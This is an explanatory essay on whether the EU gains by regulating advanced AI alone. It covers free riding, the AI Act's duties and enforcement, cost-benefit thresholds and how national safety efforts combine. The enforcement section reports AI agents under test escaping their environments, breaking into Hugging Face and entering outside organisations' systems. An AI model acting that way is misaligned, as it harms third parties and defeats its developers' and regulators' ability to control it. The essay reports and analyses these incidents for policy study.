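# Regulating advanced AI alone: the costs to one jurisdiction and the free-rider problem

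## What the question is and who regulates advanced AI today

Companies sell advanced AI models almost everywhere, but individual governments set the rules for those models. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the first comprehensive law on the subject and places binding duties on the companies that supply the most capable models. Other governments have not promised to match it. Regulation is unilateral when one jurisdiction adopts binding rules without such a promise, and the usual objection is that this jurisdiction alone bears the burden of rules that also benefit others.

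Suppose a developer in California wants to sell a new model in Europe. To comply with the AI Act, it runs tests it would otherwise have skipped, finds that the model gives usable help to someone attacking a hospital's network, and fixes the fault before release. It then sells the same model in Brazil and Japan, where people are now a little safer although neither they nor their governments paid anything for it. The developer bore most of the cost, but Europeans also funded the regulator and may have faced a later launch or a higher price.

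The gain to Brazilians and Japanese is a spillover, an effect of one jurisdiction's policy on people outside it. Spillovers can also be harmful. If the developer responded to the European rule by launching in Brazil first and treating the early months there as a trial, Brazilians would bear a risk that Europeans had avoided.

Some of the gain is also a public good, meaning that nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Paul Samuelson, in "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954), singled out goods with the second property. He also saw that if each person's bill for such a good depends on how much he admits to wanting it, each has a reason to understate how much he wants it. Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), emphasized the first property, defining public goods as those a group cannot feasibly withhold from any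 of its members. He argued that self-interested members of a large group will not pay for such a good unless something compels or separately rewards them, even when all of them would be better off if everyone paid. Enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others is called free riding. A global public good has these properties across borders, so the free riders can be whole countries.

Some kinds of AI safety fit the definition better than others. A company can withhold safety that it builds into a product, since the developer could sell Brazil a version without the fix. But when safety work prevents a harm that would cross borders, no one can exclude a country from the benefit. If the tests stop someone from using the model to design a pathogen, Brazilians are spared the epidemic along with everyone else, whichever version of the model they use.

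Complaints about free riding tend to combine three separate questions. The first is whether the EU's rules are worth it for Europeans, which depends on what they gain and what they lose in money and delayed products. The benefits that people elsewhere, such as Brazilians, get for free don't affect that comparison. The second is whether the rules lower the risk if other countries stay out. That depends on where the danger comes from, because even a rule that places little burden on Europeans may achieve little if the model that does the damage was never offered for sale in Europe. The third is whether it is fair that Europeans bear the burden, and someone can think the arrangement unfair but still worth having. The questions are connected because a government that gets some safety for free may do less of its own, in which case free riding reduces the total amount of safety as well as being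 unfair.

### Buyers and builders

A government's power over a model depends heavily on whether the developer works on its territory. In a market jurisdiction, people buy and use advanced AI that companies mostly develop elsewhere. Its government can set conditions for sale and, as a last resort, shut the product out, which does some harm to its own users. A developer jurisdiction hosts leading developers and can restrain them directly. It can send inspectors to the office or stop a training run before there is anything to sell, but it risks its own industry's lead.

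The EU is mainly a market jurisdiction. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from European ones. That count is two years old, and "notable" is a wider category than "frontier", but events in 2026 fit the same pattern. In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke about AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that had escaped human control. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, she named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as the developers, all American or American-owned.

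Europe does have developers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed a voluntary code for complying with the Act. Eight are headquartered in the United States and roughly as many in Europe. Few of the European signatories compete at the frontier; Mistral AI in Paris is usually cited as an exception. European officials' discussions also reflect a buyer's concerns. In September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, gathered senior officials outside Brussels. Satariano and Kang report in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the region's new AI "czar", outlined ways for Europe to profit from using the technology, while others at the meeting raised its dangers.

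### What the AI Act requires

The Act's rules for models bind any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains. They also cover companies that give their models away in the course of business. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a working test, which is whether the model can generate language and whether its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

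Every provider of such a model has four duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* gives in full:

- keep technical documentation, including the training process and the test results, and hand it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for obeying EU copyright law
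- publish a summary of the content used for training

Open-source providers that publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and related information are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model falls into the higher category.

That higher category is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, where "systemic" refers to large-scale harm. The European Commission's examples are easier access to chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the ordinary threshold. The Commission cites a 2024 estimate that training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros. It is reviewing the threshold, and can already place a model below it in the category based on evidence such as the model's capabilities or number of users.

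A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be well before training ends. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The Californian developer's extra tests come under the duty to evaluate.

These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's FAQ. The EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment screening, to December 2027 at the earliest (Kerr-Shaw, Simon and colleagues, 2026, *AI Act State of Play*).

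Companies that sign the code of practice can show compliance by following it, while those that don't sign have the same duties but must prove in some other way that they meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta rejected the whole code as too restrictive. TechInformed found no Chinese company among the early signatories, and none of the large Chinese developers is on the list now.

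### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could talk with providers but not compel them. It gained that power on 2 August 2026. *Article 91* of the Act lets it request documents and information. If the answers fall short, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate the model, through independent experts if necessary, and to request access to it, including its source code. *Article 93* lets the Commission request safety measures and, as its strongest step, ask a provider to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

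*Article 101* sets the fines at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can be fined for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, withholding documents, misleading the Commission or refusing access to a model. A company with €20 billion in yearly revenue would risk a fine of up to €600 million, even if it earned most of that revenue outside the EU. The Act's prohibitions carry higher fines. The maximum for violating the ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images is 7% of turnover or €35 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

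The staff behind these powers is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36 people, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 for this work by 2030. The AI Office describes technical talks with providers as "a first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and keeps its formal powers for cases that talks do not settle.

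Even so, the AI Office used the mildest of its powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. The questions covered security, the use of outside experts to test models, and monitoring after release.

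A harder case came from the developers' own test environments. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission put further questions to both companies on 6 November (the date given in DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them took place in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had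 changed since. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that Brussels still lacked the whole picture and had learnt of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. This is awkward for a market jurisdiction, which depends on foreign laboratories for most of what it knows about them.

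It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this exemption covers the escapes. But a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that although the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its use. No court has ruled on the question. If the lawyers are right, the EU has little control over the stage at which both incidents began, even if it can threaten large fines later.

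Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies before the end of 2026 or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine or any breach of the model rules by either company.

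### The United States and China

The two main developer jurisdictions, the United States and China, regulate AI differently from the EU, and Euronews' *Laws, pledges or an iron grip?* (2026) describes the three approaches as sharply different. The United States hosts most of the leading developers but, as of autumn 2026, has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's rules for models. The federal government relies on pledges, including a voluntary accord that the Associated Press reported in September 2026, while states such as California and New York set binding rules. China has binding national rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have been responsible for what their systems produce, and many must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. These rules do not apply to models developed in China but not offered to the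 public there, so they do not cover a Chinese laboratory that serves only foreign customers or the training of a model that has not been released.

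## When it pays one jurisdiction to act alone

Two conditions, one for the jurisdiction and one for the world, show when free riding stands in the way of a useful rule.

Let C be the cost of a set of rules, B the benefit to the whole world, and s the share of that benefit that falls inside the jurisdiction. Suppose for now that the jurisdiction bears the whole cost. It gains by acting alone if

s × B > C, or equivalently B > C ÷ s

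while the world as a whole gains if

B > C.

Suppose a jurisdiction would pay €1 billion for rules and receive a twentieth of their benefit. Rules worth less than €1 billion to the world are a waste whoever pays for them. The jurisdiction gains by adopting rules alone if they are worth more than €20 billion, because more than €1 billion of the benefit then stays at home. Free riding blocks useful action only between these two thresholds. Rules worth €10 billion would leave the world €9 billion better off, but a government that looks after its own citizens will turn them down because those citizens would pay €1 billion for €500 million of safety.

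A market jurisdiction rarely bears the whole cost of its rules. American developers and their shareholders bear part of the cost of EU rules, so Europe gains from acting alone at a lower total benefit than if it bore the full cost. If Europeans bear half the cost in the example, they gain once the total benefit passes €10 billion. But a jurisdiction whose share of the cost is smaller than its share of the benefit may adopt rules that cost the world more than they are worth.

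Governments also choose how strict to make their rules, and the same test applies to each additional step. A government acting only for its own citizens will stop tightening its rules when the next step would leave them worse off, even if that step would be well worth taking for the world as a whole. So a jurisdiction can gain from acting alone and still do less than would be best for everyone.

### Why large members pay more

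Mancur Olson was pessimistic about collective action mainly in large groups where each member receives a tiny share of the benefit. He made an exception for "privileged" groups, in which at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it even if it has to pay the full cost. This is the same condition as above, applied to the member with the most to gain. The world's nearly 200 countries are therefore a privileged group for any rule that at least one of them would find worth adopting alone.

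Olson contrasted this with an "intermediate" group, in which no member gains enough to act alone but there are few enough members to notice what the others do. Such a group may provide the good, but only if its members coordinate. Rules that aren't worthwhile for the EU alone might still be worthwhile for the EU, the United States and a few others together. Olson also saw that a privileged group can fail if several members would each gain enough to act alone but each waits for another. He thought they were unlikely to keep making that mistake forever, but AI changes within months, so they might still act too late.

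In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) worked out how groups of countries share a burden. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that can buy defence at the same price. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy more because it has more to protect. As allies, each also benefits from what the other buys, so at their old levels of spending both have more defence than they would choose to pay for. Big Atlantis cuts back until the total equals what it would have bought alone. That is already more than Little Atlantis wanted, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. In a more realistic version, the free defence leaves Little Atlantis with extra money, some of which it spends on defence, but it still pays less than its proportional share.

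The authors tested this using 1964 data for 14 NATO members. Members with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of national income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. But Kwon (1998), in *Retests on the Theory of Collective Action*, found that by the 1970s economic size no longer predicted contributions to international organisations, and suggested looking at members' incentives more broadly. Zeckhauser has since defended the theory with other cases, such as the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, in which Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts to keep the price up. Size seems to be a fair guide to how much a country stands to gain from a public good, but it doesn't reliably predict how much the country will contribute.

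Olson and Zeckhauser argued that if NATO's smaller members formed a union, they would have reason to contribute more, because a union takes account of the benefits to all its people. The same reasoning applies to the EU, which counts the safety that AI rules give to both Danes and Germans, whereas Denmark acting alone would ignore the benefit to Germans.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that EU rules cost Europeans €30 billion over ten years, and that their only benefit is to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. The EU has about 450 million people and the world about 8.2 billion.

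To compare lives with money, economists use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay €300 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay €3 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is €3 million. At that value, the lives of the EU's 450 million people are worth €1,350 trillion. The rules' €30 billion cost is about 0.0022% of this, so they are worth their cost to the EU alone if they cut the chance of the catastrophe by at least about 0.0022 percentage points, or 1 in 45,000. Each person in the EU would then pay €67 over ten years for a 1-in-45,000 reduction in their chance of dying.

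If everyone's life is valued at the same €3 million, the world gains if the cut is at least 0.00012 percentage points, or about 1 in 820,000. Free riding is an obstacle only if the true cut lies between the two figures, which differ by a factor of 18 because the world has 18 times as many people as the EU. The table shows the effect of changing the inputs one at a time, and then of making four unfavourable changes together.

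| Assumption | Cut at which the EU gains (percentage points) | Cut at which the world gains (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.0022 | 0.00012 |
| Cost of €100 billion | 0.0074 | 0.00041 |
| Value of a life €1 million | 0.0067 | 0.00037 |
| Value of a life €10 million | 0.00067 | 0.000037 |
| Catastrophe kills one person in ten | 0.022 | 0.0012 |
| Benefit comes after ten years, discounted at 7% a year | 0.0044 | 0.00024 |
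| €100 billion, €1 million, one in ten, and discounting | 0.44 | 0.024 |

No single change raises the EU's threshold above a few hundredths of a percentage point, but all four together multiply it by about 200. The threshold also depends on population. A country of 10 million people that adopted the same rules at the same cost would need a cut of 0.1 percentage points, 45 times what the EU needs.

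Using one value for all lives is a moral choice as well as a simplification. Official values reflect what people are willing to pay, which tends to be less in poorer countries. If lives outside the EU were valued at €1 million, the world's threshold would rise to 0.00033 percentage points while the EU's stayed the same, so the range in which free riding matters would shrink.

### Two published calculations

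In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley did this kind of calculation for the United States. They considered spending less than $400 billion over ten years on a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They judged that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

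With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Cutting the risk of one by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. They valued each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, which gave a benefit of $1.27 trillion. They then assumed that the country pays at the start and receives the whole benefit after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit was $646 billion, still well above the cost. With inputs they consider more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit was more than 20 times the cost.

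These sums count only national benefits, though Shulman and Thornley mention the lives of foreigners as an additional reason to act. They also give an example between the two thresholds, a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious inputs, it is too expensive for the United States alone, but a coalition that split the cost would gain from it.

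But their result gives only limited support to AI regulation. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, and most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics. Their estimate of the cut in risk is a judgement about the whole package. The AI part would fund research and policy work, whereas binding rules impose costs through compliance and delay. Still, the same method can be applied to the AI part alone. On their cautious inputs, spending $10 billion on AI safety and governance would pay for itself for Americans if it cut the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points.

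Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked how much spending would be best. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and efforts to reduce a one-time risk of extinction, and stops spending on safety when another dollar of consumption is worth more than the further reduction in risk. At the best level of spending,

safety spending ÷ consumption = responsiveness × risk × value of life

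where responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones starts with rough lower bounds of 0.01 for responsiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life (about $10 million for an average American). Multiplying them gives 1.8%, so it could be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP.

Jones's full model gives much larger numbers. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over a decade, unlimited spending could remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mainly because the risk was low and spending did little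 to reduce it.

The baseline figure is hard to reconcile with Jones's value for a life. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 to each American. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each of them about $134,000, based on his figure of $85,000 for GDP per person. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare the gain with one year of lost consumption, though the spending lasts ten. If so, correcting this would reduce the best level of spending in the baseline case to zero. Jones's simpler point still holds, because removing a 1% risk of death altogether would be worth about $100,000 per American, but whether a government should spend the money depends on how cheaply it can reduce the risk.

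In Jones's model, the same representative person, with an American's income and value of life, both pays and benefits. The model therefore does not separate national from global benefits, and it includes no foreigners and no free riding.

The two papers also differ on how much spending would reduce the risk. On Jones's baseline inputs, $400 billion would cut the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the smallest cut that Shulman and Thornley expect from their broader package. For the €30 billion in the EU example, treating a euro as a dollar, the cut would be about 0.0004 percentage points at Jones's rate and 0.0075 at Shulman and Thornley's lower estimate. At Jones's rate, the world would gain from the rules but the EU alone would not. At Shulman and Thornley's, the EU would gain more than three times what it paid. Neither paper measured how well the spending works, and Jones,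 quoted by Gilson (2026), has said that he cannot tell exactly what the right number is.

### Doubts about the risk and its value

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the risk from past frequencies. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of those they use, and note that in an earlier survey, researchers' answers changed implausibly with small changes in wording.

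They reply that the estimates need not be accurate, because the risk often only has to exceed some low value. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the true risk is 1% when others put it at 10%, but it is less convincing as a defense of any particular rule. No one can observe a change in risk of two thousandths of a percentage point, so supporters of almost any rule could claim that it achieves one. If the threshold is low, a rule that works would be worth its cost to the EU. Its supporters still have to explain how the rule would prevent a catastrophe, and why developers or other governments would not have prevented it anyway.

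Climate economists have more data and still disagree about whether acting alone pays. *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay for Itself?* (Bilal and Känzig, 2025) estimates that a ton of carbon dioxide does $216 of damage to the EU and $226 to the United States. At those values, each would gain by cutting over 80% of its emissions alone. With conventional estimates of the damage, the worthwhile cut is about a tenth as large. The two calculations use different estimates of the harm from warming but the same number of free riders.

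Voters also may not value small probabilities the way the calculation assumes. Economists derive the value of a statistical life from surveys and behavior, such as how much extra pay people require for dangerous work. The risks in those studies are often around 1 in 10,000 a year, and they fall on individuals. Applying the same value to a much smaller change in the chance that everyone dies at once is a large extrapolation. The right value might be higher. Shulman and Thornley point out that some official bodies have recommended valuing the prevention of cancer deaths more highly than that of accidental deaths, because dying of cancer tends to be worse. They think the same applies to deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic.

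Political support could still be weak. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that people find it hard to grasp how likely and how large such an event would be, and politicians have little reason to campaign for protection that few voters are asking for. Free riding also happens within countries, since a citizen who works for safer AI bears much of the burden and gets a small part of the benefit. People do accept large costs when they can see the danger, but a regulator that prevents a catastrophe cannot point to a danger the public has seen. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

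### How much of the risk a rule can reach

So far the reduction in risk has been a single number. For a rule, it is the product of four:

risk reduction = baseline risk × share of development reached × effectiveness × (1 − leakage)

The baseline risk is the chance of a catastrophe without the rule, given what companies and other governments already do. The share of development reached is the portion of dangerous development that the rule covers. Effectiveness is the fraction of that development's risk the rule would remove if nobody avoided it. Leakage is the part of this reduction lost because the activity moves or grows elsewhere.

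The table applies the formula to the starting case of the EU example, in which a cut of 0.0022 percentage points is enough for the EU to gain and 0.00012 is enough for the world to gain. The inputs are again illustrative.

| Baseline risk | Share reached | Effectiveness | Leakage | Cut in risk (percentage points) | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 20% | 0.032 | The EU alone and the world |
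| 1% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 0.0020 | The world only |
| 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 20% | 0.0032 | The EU alone and the world |
| 0.1% | 40% | 1% | 50% | 0.0002 | The world only |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1% | 50% | 0.000025 | Neither |

In the first row, the EU's benefit is about 14 times its cost. The second row changes only the share of development the rule reaches, from 80% to 5%, and the EU then pays slightly more than it gains. Other countries would still benefit, so free riding becomes an obstacle. In the last row, the rule would cost the world as a whole more than it gains, so dividing the cost more fairly would not make it worth adopting.

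Reach in the formula is the share of the danger that a rule covers, so counting companies or models can overstate it. Shulman and Thornley describe a "winner's curse" in AI development, in which the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a dangerous system. If those developers avoid the European market, a rule could cover 80% of frontier models but far less than 80% of the risk. The AI Act may also miss incidents during testing, because lawyers dispute whether it applies before a model goes on sale. If a rule drives work from careful developers to careless ones, leakage can exceed 100%, so the last term becomes negative and the rule increases the risk.

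The EU produces about 7% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and its climate policy is subject to leakage, according to EconPol's *EU Climate Policy in a Globalized World* (2025). AI rules that covered only models developed in Europe would have a similarly small reach, because few leading developers are European. But the AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever their developers are based, so its reach could be several times larger. How much larger depends on whether developers change the model itself or only the version they sell to Europeans.

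A developer jurisdiction such as the United States has a much larger reach than the EU, but that does not guarantee that acting alone pays better for it. The United States also has many people to protect and puts a high value on their lives, but its costs are likely to be higher because its industry is at stake. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, a restriction that cost Americans $1 trillion would have to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.15 percentage points to pay for itself at home. That is roughly 70 times the cut the EU needs in the example, and much of the gap comes from the difference in cost.

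### Harms that stay at home

Unilateral regulation is hardest to justify for catastrophic risks because nearly all the benefit goes to foreigners. In the worked example, which values all lives equally, Europeans receive only about 5.5% of the benefit. When a rule prevents ordinary harms, more of the benefit stays within the jurisdiction. If an EU rule stops recruitment software in Lyon from rejecting qualified women, the main beneficiaries are applicants in Lyon, and it matters little to them whether Brazil has a similar rule.

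When a set of rules prevents both kinds of harm, the domestic benefit (call it D) counts in full, and the jurisdiction gains by acting alone if

D + s × B > C

where B is now only the benefit that crosses borders. Suppose that the €30 billion rules also save Europeans €2 billion a year in fraud and unfair treatment. Over ten years this covers €20 billion of the cost. A cut of about 0.0007 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe then justifies the remaining €10 billion, a third of what the EU needed before. If the domestic savings came to more than €3 billion a year, the rules would pay for Europeans even if AI posed no catastrophic risk at all.

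Olson and Zeckhauser described the same effect in NATO. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 members but spent 7.7% of its national income on defence, a larger share than any member except the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola for purely national reasons, but its troops may also have strengthened the alliance. They concluded that such private benefits bring a group closer to providing enough of a public good.

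However, a domestic benefit helps justify only the rules that produce it. A ban on discriminatory recruitment software does nothing to stop a model from helping someone design a pathogen, so its benefits cannot justify the cost of testing models for that danger. Requirements that serve both purposes, such as monitoring models for misuse after release, are easier to justify. Fraud also crosses borders more easily than discrimination. A gang outside Europe can use a model never sold in the EU to clone a voice and call European pensioners, so the savings from fraud rules also depend on reach and leakage.

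## How national efforts combine: sum, weakest link or best effort

The calculations above assumed that a rule covering 80% of dangerous development removes sixteen times as much risk as one covering 5%. That holds only if each country's effort adds to a common total. For some kinds of safety, efforts don't add up this way, and the EU could bear large economic costs without reducing risk, or provide all the safety the world needs on its own.

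A public good's aggregation rule is the way separate efforts combine into the total supply. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally assumed a simple sum, and he analysed two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount any member supplies. His example was a low-lying island where each citizen builds the dike on his own land and the sea comes in over the lowest one. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest amount any member supplies, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and the world uses the best one.

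Suppose three jurisdictions put efforts of 8, 3 and 1 into safety. The table shows how much safety the world gets under each rule, and how that changes when one jurisdiction doubles its effort.

| Efforts | Sum | Weakest link | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3 and 1 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| First doubles to 16 | 20 | 1 | 16 |
| Second doubles to 6 | 15 | 1 | 8 |
| Third doubles to 2 | 13 | 2 | 8 |

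Suppose three jurisdictions put 8, 3 and 1 units of effort into safety. If the second doubles its effort to 6, the sum rises from 12 to 15, but the weakest link stays at 1 and the best effort at 8. The three extra units improve safety only if efforts add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the second jurisdiction would do better to help the third, where one extra unit would double everyone's safety. Under the best-effort rule, it would have to exceed 8 units itself or contribute to the leader's project.

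The temptation to free ride also depends on the rule. Under the sum rule, a country that cuts its effort by one unit saves the whole cost of that unit and shares the loss with everyone else. Under the weakest-link rule, the country with the lowest effort loses whatever safety it fails to supply. If countries are alike and match each other's efforts, each compares its own benefit with its own cost, and the answer is the same for one country as for the world, so the gap between s × B > C and B > C closes. Countries still have to trust each other, because none wants to pay for a level of effort that another won't reach. Under the best-effort rule, once one country has supplied 8, the others lose nothing by supplying zero, and the supplier still counts only its own share of the benefit.

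Hirshleifer concluded that groups underprovide public goods less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and more under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this prediction in laboratory games where players moved one after another, and the results strongly supported it.

### Barrett's five types

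In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by what countries have to do to supply them. He used the same three rules and added two more types:

- **Single best effort:** deflecting an asteroid, which one capable country or coalition can do for everyone.
- **Weakest link:** eradicating polio, which fails if the virus survives in one country.
- **Aggregate effort (the sum rule):** slowing climate change, which depends on the emissions of all countries together.
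- **Mutual restraint:** not using nuclear weapons, which depends on what countries refrain from doing.
- **Coordination:** measuring time by a common standard, which requires countries to do the same thing.

AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduces Barrett's summary table. Barrett thinks enforcement is normally not a major problem for best efforts or coordination. For example, a country that doesn't use the shared time standard mostly inconveniences itself, although a standard needs enough users to get started. He thinks aggregate efforts, mutual restraint and most weakest-link goods do need enforcement.

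In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) notes that even best-effort goods tend to be undersupplied without coordination, because leaders would rather have another capable country pay. Olson's privileged groups face the same risk.

### Weakest links in the laboratory

Carlsson, Ek and Lange compared the sum and weakest-link rules in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*. They put 580 students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common pool. Each token contributed paid something to everyone in the group, but if the group missed a target, every member lost €15. The sum rule required 150 tokens from the group in total, while the weakest-link rule required at least 15 from each member, so one member's extra tokens could not make up for another's shortfall.

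Some groups knew the exact target. Others knew only that it lay in a narrow range (140 to 160 in total, or 14 to 16 each) or a wide one (100 to 200, or 10 to 20 each). Before the main round, members made non-binding pledges to each other about what they would contribute. The table gives the average chance that a group's contributions would meet the target.

| What the group knew | Sum | Weakest link |
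|---|---|---|
| Exact target | 60% | 90% |
| Narrow range | 74% | 46% |
| Wide range | 50% | 15% |

With eight to ten groups in each cell, the differences in the sum column could be due to chance, but the fall in the weakest-link column is too large for that. People contributed about as much on average when the target was uncertain as when they knew it, so the additional failures came from a few low contributors. With the wide range, only 5% of participants in the weakest-link game gave nothing, but four groups in ten had at least one member who gave less than 10 tokens, which made failure certain.

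Pledges raised the share of weakest-link groups that reached a known target from 30%, in an earlier round without pledges, to 90%. Most participants who knew the target contributed exactly what they had pledged.

The result matters for AI because nobody knows how much safety is enough. Where a task follows the weakest-link rule, governments are in the same position as the groups with a 15% chance. They may do better than students, because they can negotiate for years and check on each other, or worse, because they differ in wealth and in what they stand to gain. Carlsson and colleagues note that when members are unequal, some may need to pay others even if they all know the target.

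Earlier experiments found less cooperation under the sum rule. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that success fell from 80% to 7% when the target became uncertain, and in a later study their participants contributed only about half of what they pledged. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites that later study as evidence that disagreement about dangerous thresholds will make developers and governments invest too little in AI safety. The Vienna results suggest a narrower conclusion, because uncertainty did the most harm where one member could undo everyone else's work. Under the sum rule, it may do little harm if people keep their promises.

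### Safety research and tests

Published safety research comes closest to a best-effort good like asteroid defence. Once one government has paid to develop a test of whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, other regulators can use it for free, and so can developers who would otherwise have had to create their own. The EU can fund such work without anyone else's agreement.

Governments already share knowledge in this way. More than 90 experts produced the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence for policymakers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it and 33 governments backed it, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Britain's technology ministry hosts the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Officials in a country that contributed nothing can read both editions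 for free, and a rival report on the same evidence would add little.

A small country can also take the lead. Singapore organised a second international meeting of AI safety researchers in May 2026, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Countries can test models together. The United States has promoted an international network of government AI safety institutes and works with other countries to test frontier models, as *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes.

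AI Impacts also put the technical side of safe AI in the best-effort class. It imagined governments leading the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In isolation, working out how to control such a system and give it suitable values would depend on the single best effort, and some government would probably make a substantial attempt. But the builders might also try to keep the benefits for their own country or faction, and preventing that requires mutual restraint. Fear of being left out could start a race in which governments neglect the technical work, so success on the technical side depends on achieving that restraint. The scenario also assumes government-led projects, whereas companies lead development today and answer to shareholders as well as regulators.

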